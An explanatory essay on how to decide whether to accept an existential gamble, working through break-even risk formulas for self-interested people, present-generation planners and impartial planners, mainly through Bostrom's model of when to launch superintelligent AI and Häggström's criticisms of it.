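# Self-interest, impartiality and gambles with humanity's future

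## What is an existential gamble, and who is judging it?

An existential gamble is a choice with some chance of a long, flourishing future and some chance of an empty universe, meaning one with no people and no other beings whose lives can go well or badly. Philosophers and economists mostly discuss such choices when arguing about particular dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and, increasingly, artificial intelligence more capable than people. All of these arguments raise the question of how high the chance of an empty universe can be before turning the gamble down becomes the better choice. The answer depends on what would happen if the chooser turned it down, and on whose lives the chooser counts.

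F is the flourishing future, E is the empty universe, and S is whatever happens if the chooser declines the gamble. Taking it leads to E with probability x and to F with probability 1 − x.

E is narrower than the common term "existential catastrophe". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) used "existential risk" for anything that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and a curtailed future can still have people in it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that works on the long-term future, gives the example of an AI that takes control of the world and conserves some humans, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. That would be a catastrophe, but the universe would not be empty. The death of every human would not guarantee E either, since animals might remain,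 or some successor to humanity whose life also matters.

S can be almost anything, such as life going on much as now, a small but secure future, or a delay before the same gamble is available again at better odds. It need not be safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing the development of superintelligent AI with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play walks away healthy. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease, who will still have the disease after declining a dangerous operation, because everyone now alive is on course to die within decades anyway. People can dispute whether this comparison fits AI, but it correctly implies that nobody can tell whether a gamble is worth taking without knowing what S is.

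### The break-even risk

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. A chooser who follows it gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good the chooser considers that outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility. S is a sure thing, so its expected utility is u(S). The gamble's expected utility is (1 − x)·u(F) + x·u(E).

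As x rises the gamble gets worse, and at some point the two options are equally good:

(1 − x)·u(F) + x·u(E) = u(S)

Rearranging gives x·[u(F) − u(E)] = u(F) − u(S), and so

x* = 1 − [u(S) − u(E)] / [u(F) − u(E)]

This is the break-even risk. The chooser prefers the gamble when the risk is below this level and the alternative when it is above. The fraction on the right measures how far S lies up the scale from E to F. The break-even risk is close to zero if S is nearly as good as F, because there is little to gain, and close to one if S is hardly better than E, because there is little to lose.

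The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a holiday example that fits the formula. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok for certain as with a lottery that gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, and the break-even risk of ending up in Amsterdam is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If Amsterdam is instead set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is 4, and the break-even risk is 1 − (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), which is still 0.25. The zero and the unit of utility are conventions, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so we can set u(E) at zero, which shortens the formula to 1 − u(S)/u(F).

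Utilities measured in this way can't be used to compare one person's gains with another's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two travellers have identical preferences, but Cardiff could be a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other. Break-even risks are easier to compare because they are probabilities. We can say that one chooser would accept a 20 per cent chance of E and another 60 per cent, even if nobody can say which of them would gain more from F.

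The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility. One of these axioms, continuity, implies that every such chooser has a break-even risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states roughly that if F is at least as good as S, and S at least as good as E, then some mixture of F and E is exactly as good as S. Someone who prefers F to S and S to E, but would refuse every gamble on F that carried any chance of E, breaks the axiom, in effect by treating E as infinitely bad. Some people may feel this way about extinction, but it is hard to hold this position about one's own death, since almost everyone will accept the small risk of crossing a road to get a better lunch.

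Health economists routinely use the same device, called the standard gamble. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025), 302 members of the British public imagined living for ten years with seizures caused by a brain tumour, and with the worry and isolation they bring. The alternative was a gamble between ten years of perfect health and a painless death within a week. The utility of the illness is the chance of perfect health at which a respondent found the two options equal, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. The average utility was 0.504 for one mild seizure a year and 0.337 for more serious seizures at least once a week, so the average break-even risks of death were about 50 and 66 per cent.

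Those figures are startling, but stated break-even risks are noisy evidence of what people value. The respondents were imagining an illness and filling in an online form that moved in steps of ten percentage points. The survey also valued a separate, very poor state of health at 0.318, compared with 0.100 in the value set recommended for British use.

### Value measured by gambles

The formula also works in reverse, turning choices into measurements of value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defines amounts of value this way. A near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than having the other future for sure. It follows that F is exactly twice as good as S when a 50–50 gamble between F and extinction is exactly as good as S. The paper sets extinction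 at 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. On that scale, the value of S is one minus the break-even risk.

Forethought's main example of an S is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any one time, free, at peace and rid of needless suffering, but confined to the solar system. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, Forethought gives it an illustrative score of 0.8 on views that put a ceiling on value. Someone with such a view would give up the common-sense utopia for a chance at the best feasible future only if the risk of extinction were below 20 per cent. On a view where value grows with the size of the future and never levels off, the illustrative score is 0.0001 and the break-even risk is 99.99 per cent. Someone who divided their confidence equally among three views,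 two of the first kind and one of the second, could average the scores to get 0.533, for a break-even risk of about 47 per cent. But Forethought calls this way of averaging arbitrary and shows that other ways can reverse which of two options ranks higher.

There is a trap in the definition. It can seem like an argument to say that F is a thousand times as good as S and that a person should therefore accept a 99.9 per cent risk of E to get it. If gambles define value, though, the premise and the conclusion are the same statement. Someone who turns the gamble down has made no mistake in arithmetic; by this definition, F is less than a thousand times as good for them. To get a real argument one needs some separate measure of how much good F and S contain, such as years of happy life, and then a reason to think that utility rises in step with it. (Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's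 utilities are anything over and above a summary of their preferences. Those who think they are can at least hope to find out about them without offering gambles.)

Forethought also assigns negative values to futures so full of suffering that they are worse than extinction. On one of its illustrative views, the worst feasible future scores −10,000, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would outweigh a near-certainty of the best. The existential gamble as defined here excludes such futures, and its bad outcome is an empty future with a value of zero.

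### Three judges

Three judges can face the same gamble, agree about all the probabilities, and still disagree about whether to take it, because E is a different loss to each of them.

For a purely self-interested person, E is only "my death". *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) formalizes this in an economic model. In every period, a person faces a chance m of dying individually and, separately, a chance M that humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about their own consumption weights consumption t periods from now by (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, the chance that they will still be alive to enjoy it. The two risks enter this weight in the same way, so it makes no difference to this person whether they die alone or along with everyone else.

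The symmetry breaks if the person cares about descendants. Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. In a family line of constant size, they make up for individual deaths completely, so m drops out of the weights and only M is left. Most people have some concern for their descendants, so the purely self-interested person is a limiting case, useful for showing what someone would choose from self-interest alone.

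The second judge is a planner who gives equal weight to everyone alive and counts nobody else. The planner holds a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. E is now everyone's death. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years, on average, from each of some six billion lives, assuming nobody then alive would live long enough to share in a vast future. He called this a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease.

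The break-even risk can be the same for billions of people as for one. If everyone stood to gain and lose the same amounts, the planner would multiply u(F), u(S) and u(E) by the same population, which would cancel out of the fraction. But people differ in age and health, so the planner's break-even risk would be something like an average, which might suit neither an 80-year-old nor a 20-year-old.

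An impartial planner who counts everyone who might ever live sees a much larger loss in E, because it includes every later life as well as all those deaths. The planner's own interests count exactly as much as anyone else's. The simplest version of this planner holds the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. That sum can be very large. Bostrom's most conservative estimate in *Astronomical Waste* was that the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ biological humans. Philosophers dispute whether it is a loss to anyone, or a loss at all, if those people never exist, and much of the disagreement between the two planners depends on that question.

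### The numbers

The same example applies to all three. A person has 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if F comes about (both figures are from Bostrom's 2026 paper). For the impartial planner, F contains 10¹⁸ happy life-years, and S, a modest permanent future, contains 10¹⁴.

| Judge | What E is | Value of E | Value of S | Value of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely self-interested person | My death | 0 years | 40 years | 1,400 years |
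| Planner who counts only existing people | Everyone's death | 0 years | 40 years each | 1,400 years each |
| Impartial planner | Everyone's death and the loss of all later lives | 0 life-years | 10¹⁴ life-years | 10¹⁸ life-years |

The impartial planner's numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. They could represent ten billion people living at any one time for ten thousand years, which makes 10¹⁴ life-years, or for a hundred million years, which makes 10¹⁸. The larger figure is modest beside published estimates. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill considers a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts another billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives a century, and gets 10¹⁴ expected lives from that chance alone. (Measured in life-years, the figure would be several dozen times larger.) Newberry, in *How many lives does the future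 hold*, allows for the settlement of space and estimates about 10³⁰ expected lives, but warns that this rests on simplifying assumptions. Only the ratio of F to S affects the break-even risk, and here F is ten thousand times the size of S.

The present generation also counts for very little in the planner's calculation. If eight billion people each have 40 years left, they have about 3 × 10¹¹ life-years in total, roughly one part in three million of F.

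All of these are quantities of life, but the formula needs utilities. Putting years or lives straight into it assumes that the thousandth extra year is worth as much to a person as the first, or the last billion lives as much to the planner as the first billion. There may instead be diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Risk avoidance is a separate tendency to give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but still wants to be sure of getting one.

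## What risk would a purely self-interested person accept?

The most detailed answer is in the 2026 paper in which Bostrom compares developing superintelligent AI to a dangerous operation. If launching the AI succeeds, medicine stops people ageing, and if it fails, everyone dies at once. In the simplest version of this gamble, the only alternative is never to launch, so people go on dying as they do now.

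A person with 40 years left to live, or 1,400 after a successful launch, gains life expectancy from the gamble when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

Bostrom got the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year. At a constant rate of 0.07 per cent, a person would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too.

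The general condition also allows for life getting better:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is that chance after a successful launch. If the chance stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The value of the life the person already has is therefore q₀/m₀, and the value of the life they could gain is q₁/m₁. This makes the condition the same as the break-even formula 1 − u(S)/u(F), in different notation.

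Bostrom also works out a case where success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself turns out to be incurable. His break-even risks are:

| Life expectancy after success | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, as some readers of the paper commented online, but changing it to a million years would only raise the break-even risk from 97.1 to 99.996 per cent, and 400 years would still give 90 per cent. Whether success would cure ageing at all matters much more, since using 80 years instead of 1,400 lowers the break-even risk to 50 per cent.

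### Waiting for better odds

Never launching is an odd alternative to choose, since launching later may be less risky. Similarly, a patient can delay an operation in the hope of a more skilful surgeon, though the disease may kill them first. Bostrom's second model calculates how long to wait if safety research cuts the risk by the same percentage every year.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. The person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but since the launch had only an even chance of succeeding, this takes just 1.25 points off their chance of a very long life, so waiting is clearly better. After about nine years the risk is down to 19 per cent. Another year of research would lower it by only about 2 points, and the chance of dying during that year would reduce the person's chance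 of a very long life by about 2 points as well, so a purely self-interested person would launch then.

Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate of safety progress, defined as −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction of the risk that research removes each year. The result is still a break-even risk, but the alternative to launching is now waiting a little longer. The table shows this break-even risk for several rates of progress, along with the best delays from Bostrom's paper for different starting risks.

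| Yearly cut in risk | Break-even risk | Delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | None | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
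| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper's own table also covers a starting risk of 95 per cent. For a 1 per cent yearly cut it prints a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

A person with 40 years of life to lose and 1,400 to gain would break even at a 97 per cent risk if the alternative is never taking the gamble, but at 19 per cent if the alternative is waiting while research cuts the risk by a tenth a year. People who quote the 97 per cent figure usually leave out the comparison with waiting. When a reader pressed Bostrom on the figure, he replied that he had not meant the simple model to show that such a risk was acceptable.

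A long wait is justified only when research progresses at a moderate rate. Fast research is soon finished, and a person who waits for slow research will probably die first. The rate that produces the longest delay depends on the starting risk. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the longest delay in the table is 2.6 years, when research halves the risk every year. At 50 per cent, it is 9.4 years, with a yearly cut of 10 per cent, and at 99 per cent, it is 58 years, with a yearly cut of 0.1 per cent.

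In an earlier timing model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. This led to the worry that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Bostrom's formula shows one way this could happen. If a discovery halved the risk overnight from 50 to 25 per cent, and research then kept cutting it by a tenth a year, a self-interested chooser would launch after 2.8 years instead of 9.4 without the discovery, and the risk at launch would be 19 per cent in both cases.

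### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years simply because they are distant, which economists call pure time preference. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40-year life about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk then falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

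Discounting also lengthens the delays in this model. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, Bostrom's best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, and from zero to 29 years when the yearly cut is 1 per cent. With a yearly cut of 0.1 per cent, the best delay is 142 years. Effectively no one alive today would live that long, but the model gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so about 3 in 100 would still be alive.

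A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life becomes twice as good, with the 3 per cent discount rate still in place, the now-or-never figure goes back up to 72 per cent, and the 11.3-year delay shrinks to 6.7 years. But if waiting cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the break-even risk against waiting can't go above 34 per cent, however good life becomes. Once life after the launch is good enough, little matters to the chooser except surviving to enjoy it, which is a good reason to wait for the odds to improve.

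Impatience can also start to favour an earlier launch when life afterwards would be much better, because waiting postpones that improvement. If life becomes twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, 6.7 years at 3 per cent and 5.7 years at 5 per cent.

Extra years may also have diminishing returns. As Bostrom points out, few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with $10,000 thrown in. He represents this with a standard utility function from economics,

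u(y) = y^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where y is the amount of life and γ measures how quickly extra life loses its value. His main value for γ, taken from studies in health economics, is 0.26. Doubling a life then multiplies its utility by about 1.67, and a person would risk death to double their remaining years only if the risk were below 40 per cent.

This lowers the original 97 per cent only to 93, because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. In the version with discounting and a better life, it lengthens the 6.7-year delay to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is then about 21 per cent. Some people's returns may diminish much faster than this. Suppose someone would accept no more than a 10 per cent risk of death to double their remaining life. With a utility function of the same shape, they would still accept about 42 per cent to multiply it by 35. For someone to whom nothing beyond the next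 hundred years had any value, the figure would be 60 per cent. (Diminishing returns to wealth are a separate matter, and they count for more when the prize is riches instead of years.)

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, and to slow down again as they run out of easy problems. In one of his eight scenarios, the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year until then. Once the system is ready, the rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for about four months, drops to 25 per cent for a year and to 10 per cent for five years, and then settles at 2 per cent. The best pause from that point is 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, 1.3 years if it would carry 50 per cent, and 3 years if it would carry 80 per cent. Bostrom uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for developing the system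 quickly and then pausing before launch.

In another version the chooser runs safety tests during the pause, and more dangerous systems are more likely to fail them. The chooser can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. This raises expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the scenario. The gains are small partly because Bostrom assumed that the tests were infrequent and not very sensitive.

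### Everyone alive, or one person?

Bostrom wrote the paper from the standpoint of everyone now alive, as a group. To read it as advice to one self-interested person, we have to assume that this person cares about nobody else, has the average 40 years left, and has the same chance of dying every year. We also have to assume that a successful launch would give them the treatments and a failed one would certainly kill them.

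Assuming a constant chance of dying is inaccurate even for the group. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or slightly under 0.8 per cent of a world population of some eight billion. The model's rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 200 million deaths a year, so it makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. Whether to wait one more year depends on the chance of dying in that year, so the real death rate can go straight into the formula. If research cuts the risk by a tenth a year, the break-even risk is then about 6 per cent instead of 19. The break-even risk would rise as the people now alive grew older, but from a starting risk of 20 per cent they should wait several years, while Bostrom's table has them waiting eight months.

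Several readers doubted that everyone would get the treatments. But in the choice between now and never, even someone who has a one-in-ten chance of getting them, and would otherwise live out their 40 years, still has a break-even risk of 77 per cent.

Family ties would also affect when people want the launch. Someone old might want it later for the sake of their grandchildren, while someone young might want it earlier for the sake of their parents. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

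In a footnote, Bostrom treats the risk of a launch as the expected fraction of humanity it would kill. A 30 per cent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of a random 30 per cent, both for the group and for the individual. A purely self-interested person has no reason to prefer either, since their own chance of dying is 30 per cent in both. One reader objected that deliberately killing 30 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live longer would be horrible, and that the gamble is arguably worse, because if it fails nobody is left to rebuild. Bostrom answered that some people care about inequality of outcomes as well as inequality of chances. This explains why the certain deaths might seem worse than the gamble, but it doesn't make the gamble more attractive to someone who cares about extinction.

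### Age and health

Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, but he gives no figures by age. The table shows figures calculated from his formulas. It leaves out discounting, improvements in quality of life and diminishing returns, and its last two columns assume that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Years left to live | Now or never, success gives 1,400 years | Now or never, success adds 20 years | Launch or wait | Delay from a 50% risk |
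|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 99.3% | 67% | 48% | 4 months |
| 1 | 99.9% | 95% | 90% | None |

Age hardly affects the risk a self-interested person would accept when the gamble offers 1,400 years of life and the only alternative is never taking it, because everyone's remaining years are few by comparison. Age matters a great deal when the gain is modest or when waiting is possible, since someone with 60 years left can wait for better odds but someone with one year left can't.

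The row for 60 years understates how patient the young should be. It is based on a constant 1.7 per cent chance of dying each year, many times the rate for healthy people in their early twenties. At the real rate, a healthy 20-year-old would have less than a 1 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year wait, in which research would cut a 50 per cent risk to 17 per cent. A self-interested 20-year-old should therefore wait much longer than the 12.7 years in the table.

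Poor health usually means fewer years left and a lower quality of life in those years, and both raise the break-even risk. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and each would have 60 good years after a successful launch. If one is well and the other is so ill that a year is worth half as much, the healthy person should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent and the ill person up to 67 per cent.

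No single launch date can suit all of these people. A planner who counts only existing people could add up everyone's gains and losses, or give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick among them may not live until a later one.

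That depends on who counts as worse off. The launch comes sooner if the old get extra weight because they have the fewest years ahead of them, and later if the young get it because they have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second way of counting. He imagines a single dose of a treatment that would let either a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old live to 50 instead of dying at 30. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

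Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70 years, so further years add little value. This would make the best launch date much later, since the young would be risking their normal span for years of little value. He thinks the idea appeals to people because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

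If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch, and Bostrom worries that the delay could become permanent. The model itself doesn't keep extending the delay, at least in the version without diminishing returns. The break-even risk stays constant while the actual risk falls, so if the model recommends a three-year delay now, it will recommend a two-year delay a year from now. One reader had thought it would recommend three years again, because it counts only the living.

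### Surgery, roulette and consent

Surgery may be a better comparison than Russian roulette, but Bostrom's heart patient expects to live only several more months, and most people have decades. For a healthy 20-year-old, launching now is more like having a dangerous operation today to prevent a disease of old age, when surgeons are getting better every year. Surgeons can also usually estimate the danger from previous operations, whereas there have been no previous launches of superintelligence, and the formula's result is only as reliable as the estimate of x.

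The comparison also assumes that people have no other treatment to wait for. Several readers complained that Bostrom modelled safety research in detail but never estimated how likely ordinary medicine was to slow ageing without superintelligence. He does test how such progress would affect the best time to launch. In a scenario where the system is ready and the risk is 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If death rates before the launch had already fallen to the level he expects superintelligence to bring, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a 3 per cent discount rate and 14.9 years at 1.5 per cent. In his replies he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that it had so far been slow. Other readers suggested cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. He thought there was a decent chance that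 the technology already worked, but noted that almost nobody used it.

Some readers feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. The existential gamble excludes these by definition, but a self-interested person facing a real launch couldn't ignore them. Each would add a negative value to the sum and lower the acceptable risk.

A patient can also refuse treatment, and the mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without saying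 who should make it. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but one person's break-even risk can justify only that person's own gamble. A launch would impose the same risk on everyone else, including people whose break-even risk is much lower.

Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He guesses, without survey evidence, that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, would not answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent, and would think the question mad. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to act on the view that these people are confused about their own interests. A purely self-interested person is a simplification, and a real person's low answer might reflect concern for others, distrust of the promised prize, dislike of the idea or a mistake about probability.

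Häggström's harshest criticism is about what the paper leaves out. Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as the mere output of a calculation. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy, and he told readers that he would not endorse its standpoint, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view and thinks it worth finding out what each part implies, which is a common approach in philosophy. But he also states some conclusions without the condition that only existing people's interests count, including the claim that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

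The omission makes a large difference to the results. In the model, if everyone now alive enjoys 1,400 happy years, the outcome is equally good whether humanity then dies out or countless generations follow. One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. This holds only if the risk was below their break-even level, but for people with short lives and the prospect of a long enough one, that level could be well over 90 per cent. Humanity would be unlikely to survive many such gambles. Bostrom replied that governments mostly serve their current citizens and give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

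Even a little concern for later generations changes the best launch date considerably. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by 5 per cent a year. In Bostrom's model, a purely self-interested person would launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 per cent, with a life expectancy of 774 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16 per cent. An impartial planner might well wait longer.

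## What risk would an impartial planner accept, and when do the two disagree?

An impartial planner has very little reason to hurry, at least on the total view with linear value, where twice as much good is always twice as valuable. *Astronomical Waste* argues for this conclusion, though Bostrom begins by making the case for haste as strong as he can. Stars are already giving off energy that people could be using to live. He estimates that the local supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and supposes that ten billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling them then prevents more than ten trillion human lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

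On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any act of philanthropy. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades, whereas extinction would prevent it entirely.

Suppose settlement has a chance p of happening and would last L years if it began on time. The planner can raise that chance by Δ, at the price of starting D years late. The two options are equally good when

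(p + Δ)·(L − D) = p·L

which gives D = L·Δ / (p + Δ).

If L is a billion years and p is close to one, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of ten million years. If p is a half, it is worth nearly twenty million. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". The vast numbers of stars and people multiply both sides of the equation and cancel out, so only the lengths of time matter, and someone who finds those numbers fanciful can still accept the conclusion. In the running example, F is ten billion people at a time for a hundred million years, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about one in a hundred million.

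Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who hold the total view. He thinks this holds with some discounting of future goods, but it can't hold with much. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only one or two years.

The 2003 paper also considers a planner who counts only existing people. If none of them could live to see the stars settled, extinction would be one large disaster among others, and Bostrom saw no easy answer to what this planner should do. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough such as a cure for ageing in our lifetimes below about 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of an enormously long and rich life could be worth a great deal, unless extra life and greater mental powers have sharply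 diminishing returns. (Money does seem to have them. Bill Gates, he observed, did not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means.)

A planner who hopes for such a breakthrough has to weigh extinction against deaths from old age, so speed matters as well as safety. Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies that trade-off. He wrote in 2003 that, under the total view, safety should always take priority over speed when the two conflict.

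### Never, later, or a smaller future

Whether the self-interested person takes more risk than the planner depends on what happens if they decline the gamble. The table compares three alternatives, using 40 and 1,400 years for the person and 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ life-years for the planner.

| If the chooser declines | Person's break-even risk | Planner's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever takes the gamble | 97.1% | 99.99% |
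| The gamble comes round again in 70 years with a 1% risk | 97.1% | 1% |
| Humanity has a modest permanent future with 1,400-year lives | 0% | 99.99% |

If the alternative is never taking the gamble, both the person and the planner should accept enormous risks. The person needs at least a one-in-35 chance of success and the planner at least one in 10,000, so they disagree only when the chance is between those figures.

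The planner would not necessarily accept more risk than the person. If humanity's yearly chance of extinction is constant, its life expectancy is one divided by that chance, just as for a person. With ten billion people alive at any time, 10¹⁴ life-years corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, and 10¹⁸ corresponds to one in a hundred million. The planner's break-even risk of 99.99 per cent therefore depends on success making humanity 10,000 times safer. If success made humanity only ten times safer, the planner's break-even risk would be 90 per cent, which is lower than the person's.

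Some opponents of an AI pause argue as if a pause meant never developing superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) considers that outcome worse than running a moderate existential risk. On this view, a pause would break the momentum of investment, and progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. But chips that keep improving would presumably make superintelligence possible eventually, so this sounds more like a long delay, which to the planner is completely different from never developing it.

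The 70-year delay in the table comes from a forum post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*. The post describes a choice between launching AI today, with a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and launching it in 70 years, with a 1 per cent risk. A 55-year-old might live another 15 to 50 years without the launch, but could live for millennia if it succeeded. According to the post, launching today might make sense to this person if they were strictly selfish, but would be abhorrent to an altruist.

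In the running example, launching now gives the person 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years, against 40 from waiting. They expect to die before the later launch, so its better odds don't help them, and their break-even risk is 97.1 per cent, the same as if there were no later launch. The planner loses 70 years out of a hundred million by waiting, but raises the chance of F from 50 to 99 per cent. The planner would launch now only if the present risk were about 1 per cent or less.

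(Strictly, Bostrom's constant death rate gives the person a 17 per cent chance of surviving for 70 years. That raises the value of waiting to about 274 years, still far short of 700. A young child might do better to wait even out of pure self-interest, since anyone with more than about a 46 per cent chance of being alive in 70 years gains from the better odds.)

The planner cares about the people who would die during the wait, but they are few compared with everyone who might live later. If an earlier launch could give all eight billion people now alive 1,400 years each instead of 40, the planner would accept an extra extinction risk of about one in 90,000.

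Declining might also carry some chance that nobody ever launches, as wolajacy fears. The planner should still wait unless that chance is above about 49 per cent, because below that, waiting gives a better than even chance of F.

One reader of the forum post replied that the disagreement depends less on selfishness than on whether people give great weight to the long-term future. The arithmetic supports this, because a planner who counts only people now alive has the same break-even risk as the average person and so also takes the coin flip.

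The same reader thought that even people who care about the distant future could ignore all but one future generation, because forecasts more than about 20 years ahead are so poor. Even then, waiting would be better than the coin flip. Suppose the planner adds one generation of ten billion people, born in time for the later launch, who would also live 1,400 years if a launch succeeded. Launching now would then be worth 12.6 trillion expected life-years, and waiting 14.2 trillion.

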